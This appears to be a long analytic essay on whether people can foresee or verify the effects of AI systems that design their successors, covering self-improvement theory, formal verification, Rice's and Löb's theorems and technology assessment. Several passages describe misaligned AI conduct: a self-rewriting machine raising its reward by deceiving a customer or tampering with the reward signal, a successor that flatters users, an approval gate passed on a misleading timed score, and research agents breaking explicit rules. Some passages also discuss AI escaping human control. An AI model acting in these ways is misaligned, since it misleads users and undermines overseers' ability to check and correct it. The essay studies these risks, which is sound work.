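The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes AI research running out of human control, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend a year deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their phones. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what each survey counted as use.

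A more serious objection is that none of the usual delays in adoption apply to the AI companies themselves, which face few rules, employ expert users, and have each model before anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the speed of development matters little because risk comes from deployment. But a company that sets thousands of agents to work on its own code has deployed them, and it may be the most consequential user. Toner and colleagues, who warn of strategic surprise, add that faster research would widen the gap between the best public models and the best internal ones. Outsiders who tracked adoption would then see only how the older models were being used.

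In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can do harm without any slow process of organisational adoption. They want governments to prepare by making society more resilient, for instance with AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids. Their argument remains strong for employment, medicine and law, but it is weak for effects that start with an attacker or inside an AI company, where the first visible sign may already be large.

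### Many tools and no single self

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects to the picture of one machine rewriting itself. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, a budget and a deadline. One service might clean data, another propose a network layout, and a third test the result. Together they could automate and speed up all of AI research without any one of them having long-term aims or control over the rest. People could inspect what passes between services and replace any that performed badly.

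Drexler's more recent newsletter essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, describes the process as already under way. Researchers once derived the equations for adjusting each new kind of neural network by hand. Software called Theano automated this, which made neural networks accessible to many more people, some of whom built further tools. Drexler thinks this makes the course of AI research predictable "not in detail, but in outline". Anyone can list the remaining tasks and expect machines to take them over, even without knowing which will be automated first.

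This structure would make consequences easier to foresee. An inspector who knows that a service only removes duplicate documents can write a short list of the ways it might go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures, including "least privilege", the computer security rule that each program gets only the access its task requires.

However, harmless parts can cause harm in combination. In the example of the cheaper training recipe, one step dropped the easy examples and another brought in an AI grader. Suppose the easy examples had taught the model to contradict people politely. Then neither change alone would produce much flattery, and an inspector who approved each one separately would miss the flattery they produce together. To check combinations of twenty services, an inspector would have to examine 190 pairs, as well as groups of three or more.

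Developers also have reasons to remove the boundaries. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems free to choose their own actions will outperform tools that wait for a person to act on their output. Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI finish larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation", but they expect the resulting errors to discourage companies from doing so. Drexler mentions the fear that today's many tools will merge into one opaque agent, and thinks the effort to prevent this is "probably adequate". The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's research agents work in separate environments, much as Drexler would want, but each is a general-purpose model that chooses its own experiments. The company already rates a quarter of its internal research at AL4, with AI in the lead.

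### Growth that levels off

An endless series of improvements can have a limit. The example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) is a system in which each improvement is half as large as the last:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The system improves itself for ever and never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges theories that predict an intelligence explosion. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and approaches infinity at eighteen. Curves like this have misled people before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the world's population, and it reached infinity in 2026. It is now late 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion.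 Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts such growth, sustained over several orders of magnitude, needs very good evidence, though he doesn't say that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

His main evidence on the other side is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the foolish fish get caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chips kept doubling in capacity every two years only because the industry expanded its research enormously.

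The chip figures also pose a problem for Thorstad's argument, though. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort, which must have grown about eighteenfold, doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity. If the chips had been doing the research, and nothing else had been scarce, one doubling of capacity would have supplied the effort for several more, and progress would have accelerated. Diminishing returns stop a self-improving process only when each doubling of effort produces less than one doubling of whatever supplies the effort.

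Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, make this reply about software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They estimate that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put it above the threshold. They accept that a fixed supply of computing power and training runs that last months would slow the loop. Thorstad doubts that capacity is a good stand-in for intelligence. According to a summary of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks hardware improvements over the past fifty years have each added less and less intelligence. That would lower the ratio, but nobody has a unit of intelligence with which to calculate it.

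*Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, who has since joined Anthropic, had an AI agent speed up the training of a small chatbot. He had already cut the training time to just over two hours. The agent cut it to an hour and 48 minutes in two days, and to an hour and 39 minutes in another five. It found speedups that an expert had missed, but its daily gain fell from about six minutes to under two. A week's work on one small model can't show the limit for large ones, or whether a better agent would find a new approach.

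Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in October 2026 that the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself was "nonsense". He pointed out that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades. A system that really improved itself, he said, would also have to improve its training and its hardware, and "test it exhaustively in real world settings". AI already does a little to improve training and hardware, though it is far from being able to run a chip factory. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to distribute work that saved 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power, and a separate change that sped up the training of the company's Gemini model by 1%.

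The third requirement is the hardest to automate. It is also the easiest to skip, because nothing forces a company to test a successor exhaustively before using it to build the next one. A company that does this testing will move more slowly but know more about what it has built, so Bentley's condition slows careful companies more than it slows development in general.

Research judgement may be scarce too. Peter Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, 2026). The original researchers rejected both of the agents' versions. The agents had some promising ideas, but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. The test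 covered only two papers, and the judges knew that a machine had written the versions they read. If the finding holds up, judgement could remain a bottleneck for the whole process, however fast the coding gets (an instance of Amdahl's law).

Slower growth gives people time, but they still need to know what to look for. The successor that flattered its users was cheaper to train than the model before it, but no more intelligent.

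### Forecasting the total

Meta's engineers could estimate how many chips would fail during a training run without knowing which ones. AI developers make a similar forecast about the model itself. In training, a model predicts the next token of each example, and its loss is the average penalty for having given the actual token too low a probability. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that this loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. A common form of the curve, known as a scaling law, is:

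L(C) = c + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used for training. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Engineers train several small models, find the values of a, b and c that fit them best, and use the formula to predict the loss of a model far larger than any they have built. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way in 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

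The forecast is impressive, but it gives little information about what a model will be able to do. The formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 predicts that ten times the computing power of their Chinchilla model would lower the loss from about 1.94 to 1.86. No one can tell from those two numbers whether the larger model will be able to debug a program or deceive a tester.

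Skills are harder to predict partly because many tasks require every step to be right. A model that gets each step right with probability p will complete twenty independent steps with probability p²⁰. That is 1% when p is 0.80, 12% when it is 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a sudden leap in ability on the whole task. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to emerge abruptly for this reason, and that the leaps disappear when researchers give partial credit.

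Forecasters can sometimes work around this. For Llama 3, Meta predicted how much probability the large model would give to the correct answers on a science exam, then converted that into a predicted score, which was only slightly too low. But Nicholas Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in just 39% of the cases they examined, and that small changes in the set-up could alter the trend.

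Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta extended such forecasts in 2025 to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. They predicted the results of a very large training run from its early part. They also found that some methods that lead when compute is limited fall behind when there is much more of it. Agents that automate research try out their ideas on small models, so they may choose methods that do worse at larger scale. Each new training recipe they invent also needs a new curve to forecast its results.

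A forecast of a model's overall loss can also be accurate even when the model gets much worse in one area. Suppose one token in ten thousand is Welsh, and a training recipe that uses less compute doubles the model's loss on Welsh from 2 to 4. The overall loss rises by only 0.0002, so the forecast still looks accurate.

Testing can reveal effects that theory does not. In *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, an entry from the research group AI Impacts, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) set out the argument that systems nobody understands are more likely to have undesired effects. They also list the objection that people seem to develop many drugs by trial and error, with little knowledge of how they work. A drug trial lets doctors predict that roughly one patient in fifty will get a rash, though not which one. But the drug on sale is the same molecule as the drug in the trial, whereas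 each successor AI system is a new model.

### Trusting what nobody reads

Some participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought AI research tools were no more remarkable than the programming languages that replaced machine code. Programmers write in a language people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the chip, which hardly anyone reads. Narayanan sees coding agents as the next step in this progression, where each new layer of tools made programmers nearly ten times as productive. If the effects of software have stayed foreseeable through decades of unread machine code, they might stay foreseeable when agents write code that people don't read.

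Programmers can trust a compiler because it is reliable and its job is completely specified. The language definition determines what a valid program must do, and a translation that does anything else is wrong. Even so, this trust took a long time to develop. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. They generated random programs, ran them through several compilers and looked for differing results. This method works only because all the compilers are supposed to give the same result.

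Agents are much less reliable than compilers. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but measures of reliability, such as whether a model succeeds at the same task every time, improved by only five or ten percentage points. In the experiment with the two unpublished papers, the agents broke explicit rules about how long to explore and how many pages to write.

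Agents will probably become more reliable, and then the main difficulty will be specifying what they should do. The request "Make this stage of training cheaper" does not mention Welsh. A longer request could, but only if its writer had thought of Welsh. An agent could therefore carry out such a request perfectly and still produce an effect that nobody foresaw.

The comparison holds for some of the work. If an agent rewrites a routine to run faster on a chip, and the new version must give exactly the same outputs, the old routine serves as the specification. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the two match, and then they no more need to read the new code than they need to read a compiler's output. Designing a successor is a different kind of job, because the new model is supposed to behave differently from the old one.

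Compilers are also a precedent for tools that build their successors, since programmers normally use one version of a compiler to produce the next. In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how to alter a compiler so that it would insert a backdoor into Unix's login program and copy the alteration into any new version of itself. He could then delete the alteration from the source code, so that no one could find it by reading the code, and every later compiler would still inherit it.

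David A. Wheeler later developed a defence. An engineer translates the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the resulting compiler to translate the source again, and compares the output with the original compiler bit by bit. Under the right conditions the two should be identical, so any difference is a warning. But two AI systems that each designed a successor from the same request would produce different models, and both might be acceptable, so a difference between them would not be evidence of a problem.

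## The view that a successor can be trusted without being predicted

One school of theorists thinks the designers of a successor need to establish that it has certain properties, such as pursuing the aim they gave it or staying within set limits, and don't need another model to compare it with. A property can hold for everything a system does, even when nobody can predict what it will do.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

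A novice playing a chess master can predict that she will lose, but not which moves the master will make. If she could predict the moves, she could play at master level herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. The more skilled we think a player is, the less sure we are of their next move and the more sure we are that they will win.

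Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* makes the idea more precise with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. An observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either program's next move, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move the observer thought unlikely is probably good if Deep Blue plays it and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. The observer evidently knows that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win, which is information the move probabilities don't contain.

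People can foresee the outcome of a skilled agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves, but only if they know the agent's aim. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they wrote the criterion by which it chose its moves. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving the narrator to the airport in a strange city. The narrator cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. This confidence depends on knowing where the friend means to go, since a kidnapper might drive just as well. Similarly, whether a capable agent's surprising change to a training recipe is good or bad news depends on whether the agent shares the developer's aim.

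Chess is also an easy case because its rules define winning and nothing off the board counts. Developers of language models have neither advantage. They don't write a model's aims into it as a formula, and they can't infer those aims from its training without a theory of generalisation, which Pachocki says is missing.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Developers who cannot read off a successor's aim also cannot build an automatic check that correctly determines, for every possible program, whether it will behave well. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others do not, no procedure can take every possible program, always finish, and always correctly determine whether the program has that property.

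Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give a version for systems that update themselves. An automatic gate decides whether a proposed update may replace the current program. In their simplest case the current program outputs 0, and an update is an improvement if it outputs 1. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose a gate always finishes and approves exactly the updates that are improvements.
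2. Write a candidate update that contains the gate's code and can refer to its own. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist.
3. Have the candidate run the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it.
4. If the gate approves, the candidate is no improvement. If the gate rejects, it is one. The gate is wrong either way, so no such gate exists.

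A gate that makes random choices has the same limitation if it must still be right at least two thirds of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the problematic candidate harder to construct, but that candidate still exists.

The contradiction arises only if the gate handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Engineers rarely need all three. In 2003 a French tool called Astrée proved that the flight-control software of the Airbus A340, some 132,000 lines of code, would never make certain errors, such as dividing by zero. Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a single program, or stop people from writing programs in ways that make proofs easy. The Linux operating system accepts small add-on programs into its core only after a verifier has established that they will finish and will stay within their permitted memory. The verifier rejects some harmless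 programs, and programmers rewrite them in a form it can check.

A language model on its own does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so whether some 100-token prompt makes it produce a given word is decidable in principle by trying every such prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts to try, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Rice's theorem applies to the class of models with tools and unlimited memory, but exhaustive checking is already infeasible without these additions.

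Moser and colleagues also show how to recover the guarantees. If the gate scores each candidate on what it does within a time limit, and the number of candidates is limited, the gate can run them all. The guarantee then covers only the timed score, and over several generations this can go badly wrong.

A model might solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to pass any within the time limit. Its successor solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the tenth. The timed score has risen from 0 to 1, so the successor passes the gate. Each later successor gains one quick success and becomes unable to solve one more task at any speed. After five successors, the timed score is 5, but the number of tasks the model can solve has fallen from ten to five. No program in this chain is trying to deceive anyone. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer limit, which would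 expose the loss.

### From unpredictable to unsafe

Several papers draw a much stronger conclusion from these theorems. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites Rice and then offers a short proof of his own. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that nobody can consistently predict exactly what it will do.

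This is hard to fault as a claim about unaided prediction, though a developer can often learn what a program will do by running a second copy of it. Yampolskiy accepts, quoting Yudkowsky, that people may still predict outcomes, but he concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion does not follow from his proof, because a safety property can rule out some actions and leave the rest open. For example, if programmers make a chess program check each move against the rules before playing it, they can prove that it will never move a bishop like a knight, even though they cannot predict its moves. Perfect safety may still be unattainable for other reasons, as it is for bridges and aeroplanes.

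*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The paper constructs a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and harms people only if, and whenever, that calculation stops. A procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it will do harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

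The proof is valid, but the conclusion about containment depends on a demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a controller blocks it whenever it would do harm and lets it run at all other times. A controller that also blocks whatever it cannot confirm is safe would fail this definition, but it would still prevent harm. They also argue that the undecidability applies to a superintelligence because it could run any program. But web browsers run programs written by strangers, and no general method can determine which of those will stop. Browser makers handle this by restricting what any such program can access. Engineers have found and repaired flaws in these restrictions, most of which had nothing to do with the halting problem.

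Their own example now counts against their argument. A busy beaver is a very simple computer, a Turing machine with a small number of internal states, that runs as long as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that no one had yet determined whether about 40 five-state machines ever stop, and argued that judging a superintelligence must be harder than judging these. Nine years later, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled all of them in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. Their computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and establishes that the longest run among those that do is 47,176,870 steps.

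An undecidable general problem thus had a complete answer for every case in a large class. The result was also the first new busy beaver value in more than 40 years, even though the machines' rules fit on an index card. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that complicated programs are very hard to analyse, but that point doesn't depend on the theorem. They dismissed formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, because existing methods worked only for restricted programs and inputs. This was a fair description of the state of the art in 2016, but it was not a mathematical limit.

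### A machine that proves before it changes

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, designed a system that would need no outside inspector. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One deals with the world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine is doing. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the program, together with attempted proofs that

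utility if the machine makes this rewrite now > utility if it keeps its present code

The machine makes the rewrite when it finds a valid proof. Keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so the comparison covers any better rewrites that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and assuming they are consistent. The machine does not need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the program will save more time than the change takes, whatever the machine does later.

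A rewrite may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the machine proves the new one better by the standard of the old. Designers of successors would like this kind of assurance, because they could know that each later version was an improvement by the original measure without knowing what it will do.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that his machine must pass up improvements it cannot prove, since by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any given set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, any fixed proof-checking gate misses infinitely many improvements. Schmidhuber was not very concerned about Rice's theorem, which deals with infinite classes of functions, because a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life. He may have worried too little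 about the size of the search for proofs. Proving that a change to a large neural network will increase its future success in the world is far beyond current methods, and the best-known practical descendant of his design, the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses test scores instead of proofs.

The proof also guarantees only what the utility function measures. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits both equal 1, which might represent a satisfied customer. A rewrite that set those bits to 1 by deceiving the customer, or by tampering with whatever sends the signal, could still be proved to have higher utility.

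### The Löbian obstacle

If a rewrite can replace the proof searcher, the machine's proof must account for proofs that its successor will find later. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied what happens when a system tries to approve a successor much like itself. The most straightforward approach fails because of a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

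Call the two systems parent and child, and suppose that both reason with the same axioms and rules, T. The child will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent cannot predict which actions those will be, because the child may be more capable. It can still hope to reason in general terms: whatever the child does, it will have proved the action safe, so the action will be safe. For this the parent must establish in T, for every action *a*, that

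if T proves "*a* is safe", then *a* is safe

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can already prove P. The parent can therefore vouch for the child's proof that a given action is safe only if the parent can prove this itself, which defeats the purpose of leaving the decision to the child. Adding "if T proves P, then P" to T as a rule for every P makes matters worse, even though people who use a system of proof presumably believe what it proves. Applied to the false statement 0 = 1, the rule gives "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem T then proves that 0 = 1, and a system that proves this proves everything, including that every action is safe.

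The parent can trust a child that uses weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. But that child must then build a child with still weaker axioms, so each successor can prove less than the one before it, even though successors are supposed to become more capable.

Relaxing the requirement too far leads to the opposite failure, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent might want someone to press a button, today or on any later day. It trusts tomorrow's version of itself to make sure this happens, so it concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their successors because they trust their own proofs become inconsistent,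 while agents that trust them for no reason tend to be consistent but unreliable.

*Vingean Reflection*, a forum essay on the open problems, describes technical ways logicians have found between the two, such as parametric polymorphism and the consistency waterfall. The obstacle may also matter less for systems that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch some first positive results. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not choose to modify the other. They then prove that certain idealised agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

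The proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. One result concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single enormous calculation, so it has no later self to trust. Another assumes, in effect, that the agent considers its own decisions good, an assumption that Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable".

No developer now approves new models by formal proof, so the Löbian obstacle isn't delaying anyone. Fallenstein and Soares conceded in a later abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proofs as the best available model of reasoning about a mind one cannot predict. Their fairly modest lesson for developers is that an AI system's endorsement of a successor built on the same principles provides no more assurance than the case for trusting the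 system itself.

Solving the problem would also preserve the first system's aims, including any flaws in them. Someone must still give that system the right aims, a separate problem that *Embedded Agency* calls value loading.

### Seventeen million lines

The obstacle arises when the parent has to trust proofs it has not seen. A parent that checks each proof as it arrives doesn't need that trust, and a proof can be much easier to check than to find, as mathematicians have recently seen.

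On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A person reading a line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than three years to finish it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of its arguments. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands it. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

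They could do so because a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step against a few rules of logic. The kernel doesn't rely on mathematical insight or the author's reputation. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, and another in just over three minutes. Wheeler's defence for compilers also works here because all sound checkers must agree on whether a proof is valid.

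People still had to satisfy themselves about a few things. A file can pass Lean's checks and yet prove the wrong statement, or assume what it was supposed to prove, as Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) points out in its account of the checks by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sutherland confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's library defines it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described that formal statement before there was any proof to fit it to. The statement is short:

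if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which the library also defines. A specialist can compare these definitions with a textbook in an afternoon, so people have to check only a few pages instead of 17 million lines.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The logic behind Löb's theorem also means that any guarantee covering a checker's whole system of logic must rest on an assumption that the system cannot prove, and people have to accept that assumption on other grounds.

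This is largely a good model for trusting AI. Mathematicians have excellent reason to believe the result, even though nobody could read it, nobody fully understood the methods that produced it, and the author was more capable than the judges.

### What the statement would have to say

The same method works for software when someone can specify what it must do. Yang's team, whose random programs exposed hundreds of compiler bugs, also tried them on CompCert, a compiler that had mostly been proved correct. After about six years of processor time, the team had found no mistranslation in the proved part. Such proofs used to take experts years. If an AI system can help to write 17 million lines of checked proof in six weeks, proofs should take much less work, and a company could reasonably demand them for much of the code its agents produce.

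Before anyone could prove that a successor as a whole is safe, somebody would have to state that claim formally. Unlike the zeta function, "harmful effects on the world" has no mathematical definition. Alfonseca and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their imaginary machine an explicit operation called HarmHumans, but real programs do harm through ordinary operations, such as sending a message. A formal statement would need a definition of harm and a mathematical model of the world, including the people who read the message. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed research towards such models and specifications, but nobody yet has one that covers what a general-purpose AI model does.

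To prevent the flattery in the training-recipe example, a developer might require that the successor agree with mistaken users in no more than 5% of test conversations. This requirement is precise, but a model can meet it and still flatter people in conversations unlike the tests, or flatter them by leaving out bad news instead of agreeing with them.

Limits on what a system may do are easier to state than limits on the effects it may have. "This program opens no network connection" is a precise claim, and it rules out every harm that would need a connection, including harms nobody has imagined. Such a limit is one of the few precautions that offer some protection against unawareness, but that protection depends on an accurate model of the machine. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a way to extract secrets from a processor by measuring how long its operations take. Proofs that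 assumed no such timing differences did not cover it. A successor must also produce some output to be useful, and it could flatter people through that output alone.

People may also disagree about what the statement should require. The engineer's company might accept a model that is slightly worse at Welsh in return for a 30% saving, but Welsh speakers might object. A prover can work with either requirement, but somebody has to choose one first.

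## The view that effects should be assessed before they can be predicted

The company and the Welsh speakers could settle their disagreement cheaply while the training recipe is still a proposal. After the run, the company would have to retrain the model or accept the loss. Some philosophers and social scientists argue from cases like this that people should study a technology's possible effects before anyone builds it or uses it widely, and let the findings change what gets built, even though nobody can yet say which effects will occur. This is called anticipatory assessment.

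### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described the main difficulty. He argued that a technology's social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people discover the harmful ones, so much of the economy depends on the technology that it is extremely hard to control. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people understood smog, they had already built towns around driving.

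Technologies become harder to change partly because of habit and expense. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that groups with an interest in keeping a technology also form around it and obstruct attempts to control it.

The dilemma does not always hold, because people sometimes recognise a technology's harms early. American companies began to sell leaded petrol in 1923. Two years later Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial poisons, warned publicly that it was dangerous. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The long delay was mainly due to what Merton called the immediacy of interests, and a better forecast in 1923 might not have changed much.

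Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts. He advised people to make decisions they could correct, by choosing options whose errors would show up quickly and be easy to reverse. AI models partly suit this advice, because a company that keeps an old model's weights can go back to it within hours. The company's way of working is harder to restore. If agents have written most of its code for two years and the engineers who understood the older code have left, the company cannot bring back the team that could build another model like the old one.

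### An office for early warnings

In 1972 the US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment to give it early indications of what new technologies might do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Twelve members of Congress, half from each party, oversaw it. For each study the staff brought together specialists and people with a stake in the subject, examined the technology's likely effects, and described several policies and their consequences, leaving the choice to Congress.

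In a 1982 study of electronic mail, the office expected email to take over much of the Postal Service's business and the volume of ordinary mail to peak within about ten years. American mail volume did peak, but not until 2006. Although the date was wrong, the warning was enough for Congress to start thinking about postal jobs and rural deliveries.

The office closed on 29 September 1995, after a new Republican majority looked for savings. It had produced about 750 reports. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports the argument that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of its duties, and notes that critics had made very similar objections before the office existed. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* suggests that neutrality hurt the office, because it only supplied information and so struggled to show what Congress would lose without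 it. Members also complained that reports arrived after the vote, since a full study commonly took a year and a half or more. Since 2002 Congress has rebuilt some of its capacity for technology assessment inside its audit office.

### From predicting to preparing

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the work a moral basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older ethics dealt with acts whose effects stayed close to the person acting, so ordinary knowledge and good intentions were enough. The effects of modern technology reach much further in space and time. People who use it therefore have a duty to seek knowledge of its distant effects, and where that knowledge falls short, to admit their ignorance and restrain themselves. When humanity's survival is at stake, Jonas thought, people should give more weight to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss.

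That rule gives little guidance when there is a prophecy of doom on each side. One person may fear that automated AI research will escape control, and another that careful developers who give up such research will leave the field to reckless ones. The duty to find out more still applies, since both people would benefit from knowing whether their fears are realistic.

Later writers turned the duty into a set of practices. In a 2014 article that drew on a decade of work on nanotechnology, David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, described "anticipatory governance". The approach combines foresight about several plausible futures, engagement with the public, and integration, in which social scientists work inside laboratories and ask researchers about their choices as they make them. Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction. By anticipation he means building the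 ability to handle whatever comes, much as a fire drill prepares people for a fire without predicting one.

In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a similar framework for "responsible innovation", under which researchers should anticipate effects, examine their own assumptions, include the people affected, and change course in response. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, a related chapter by Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, stresses that researchers should examine the purposes of their research as well as its products. Including more people is also one of the few practical remedies for unawareness. For example, someone from Cardiff would probably have asked about Welsh early in a meeting about the cheaper training recipe.

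Stilgoe and his colleagues had tried the framework on a British project about cooling the climate with particles in the upper atmosphere. Its engineers planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, to see how the device would behave. A panel appointed by the research council that funded the project found the test safe and legal but asked for more work on how the team would explain the test's purpose, review its possible uses and find out what the public thought. The council postponed the test in 2011. The project's leader cancelled it the next year, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application that raised a conflict of interest.

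### Choosing for several futures

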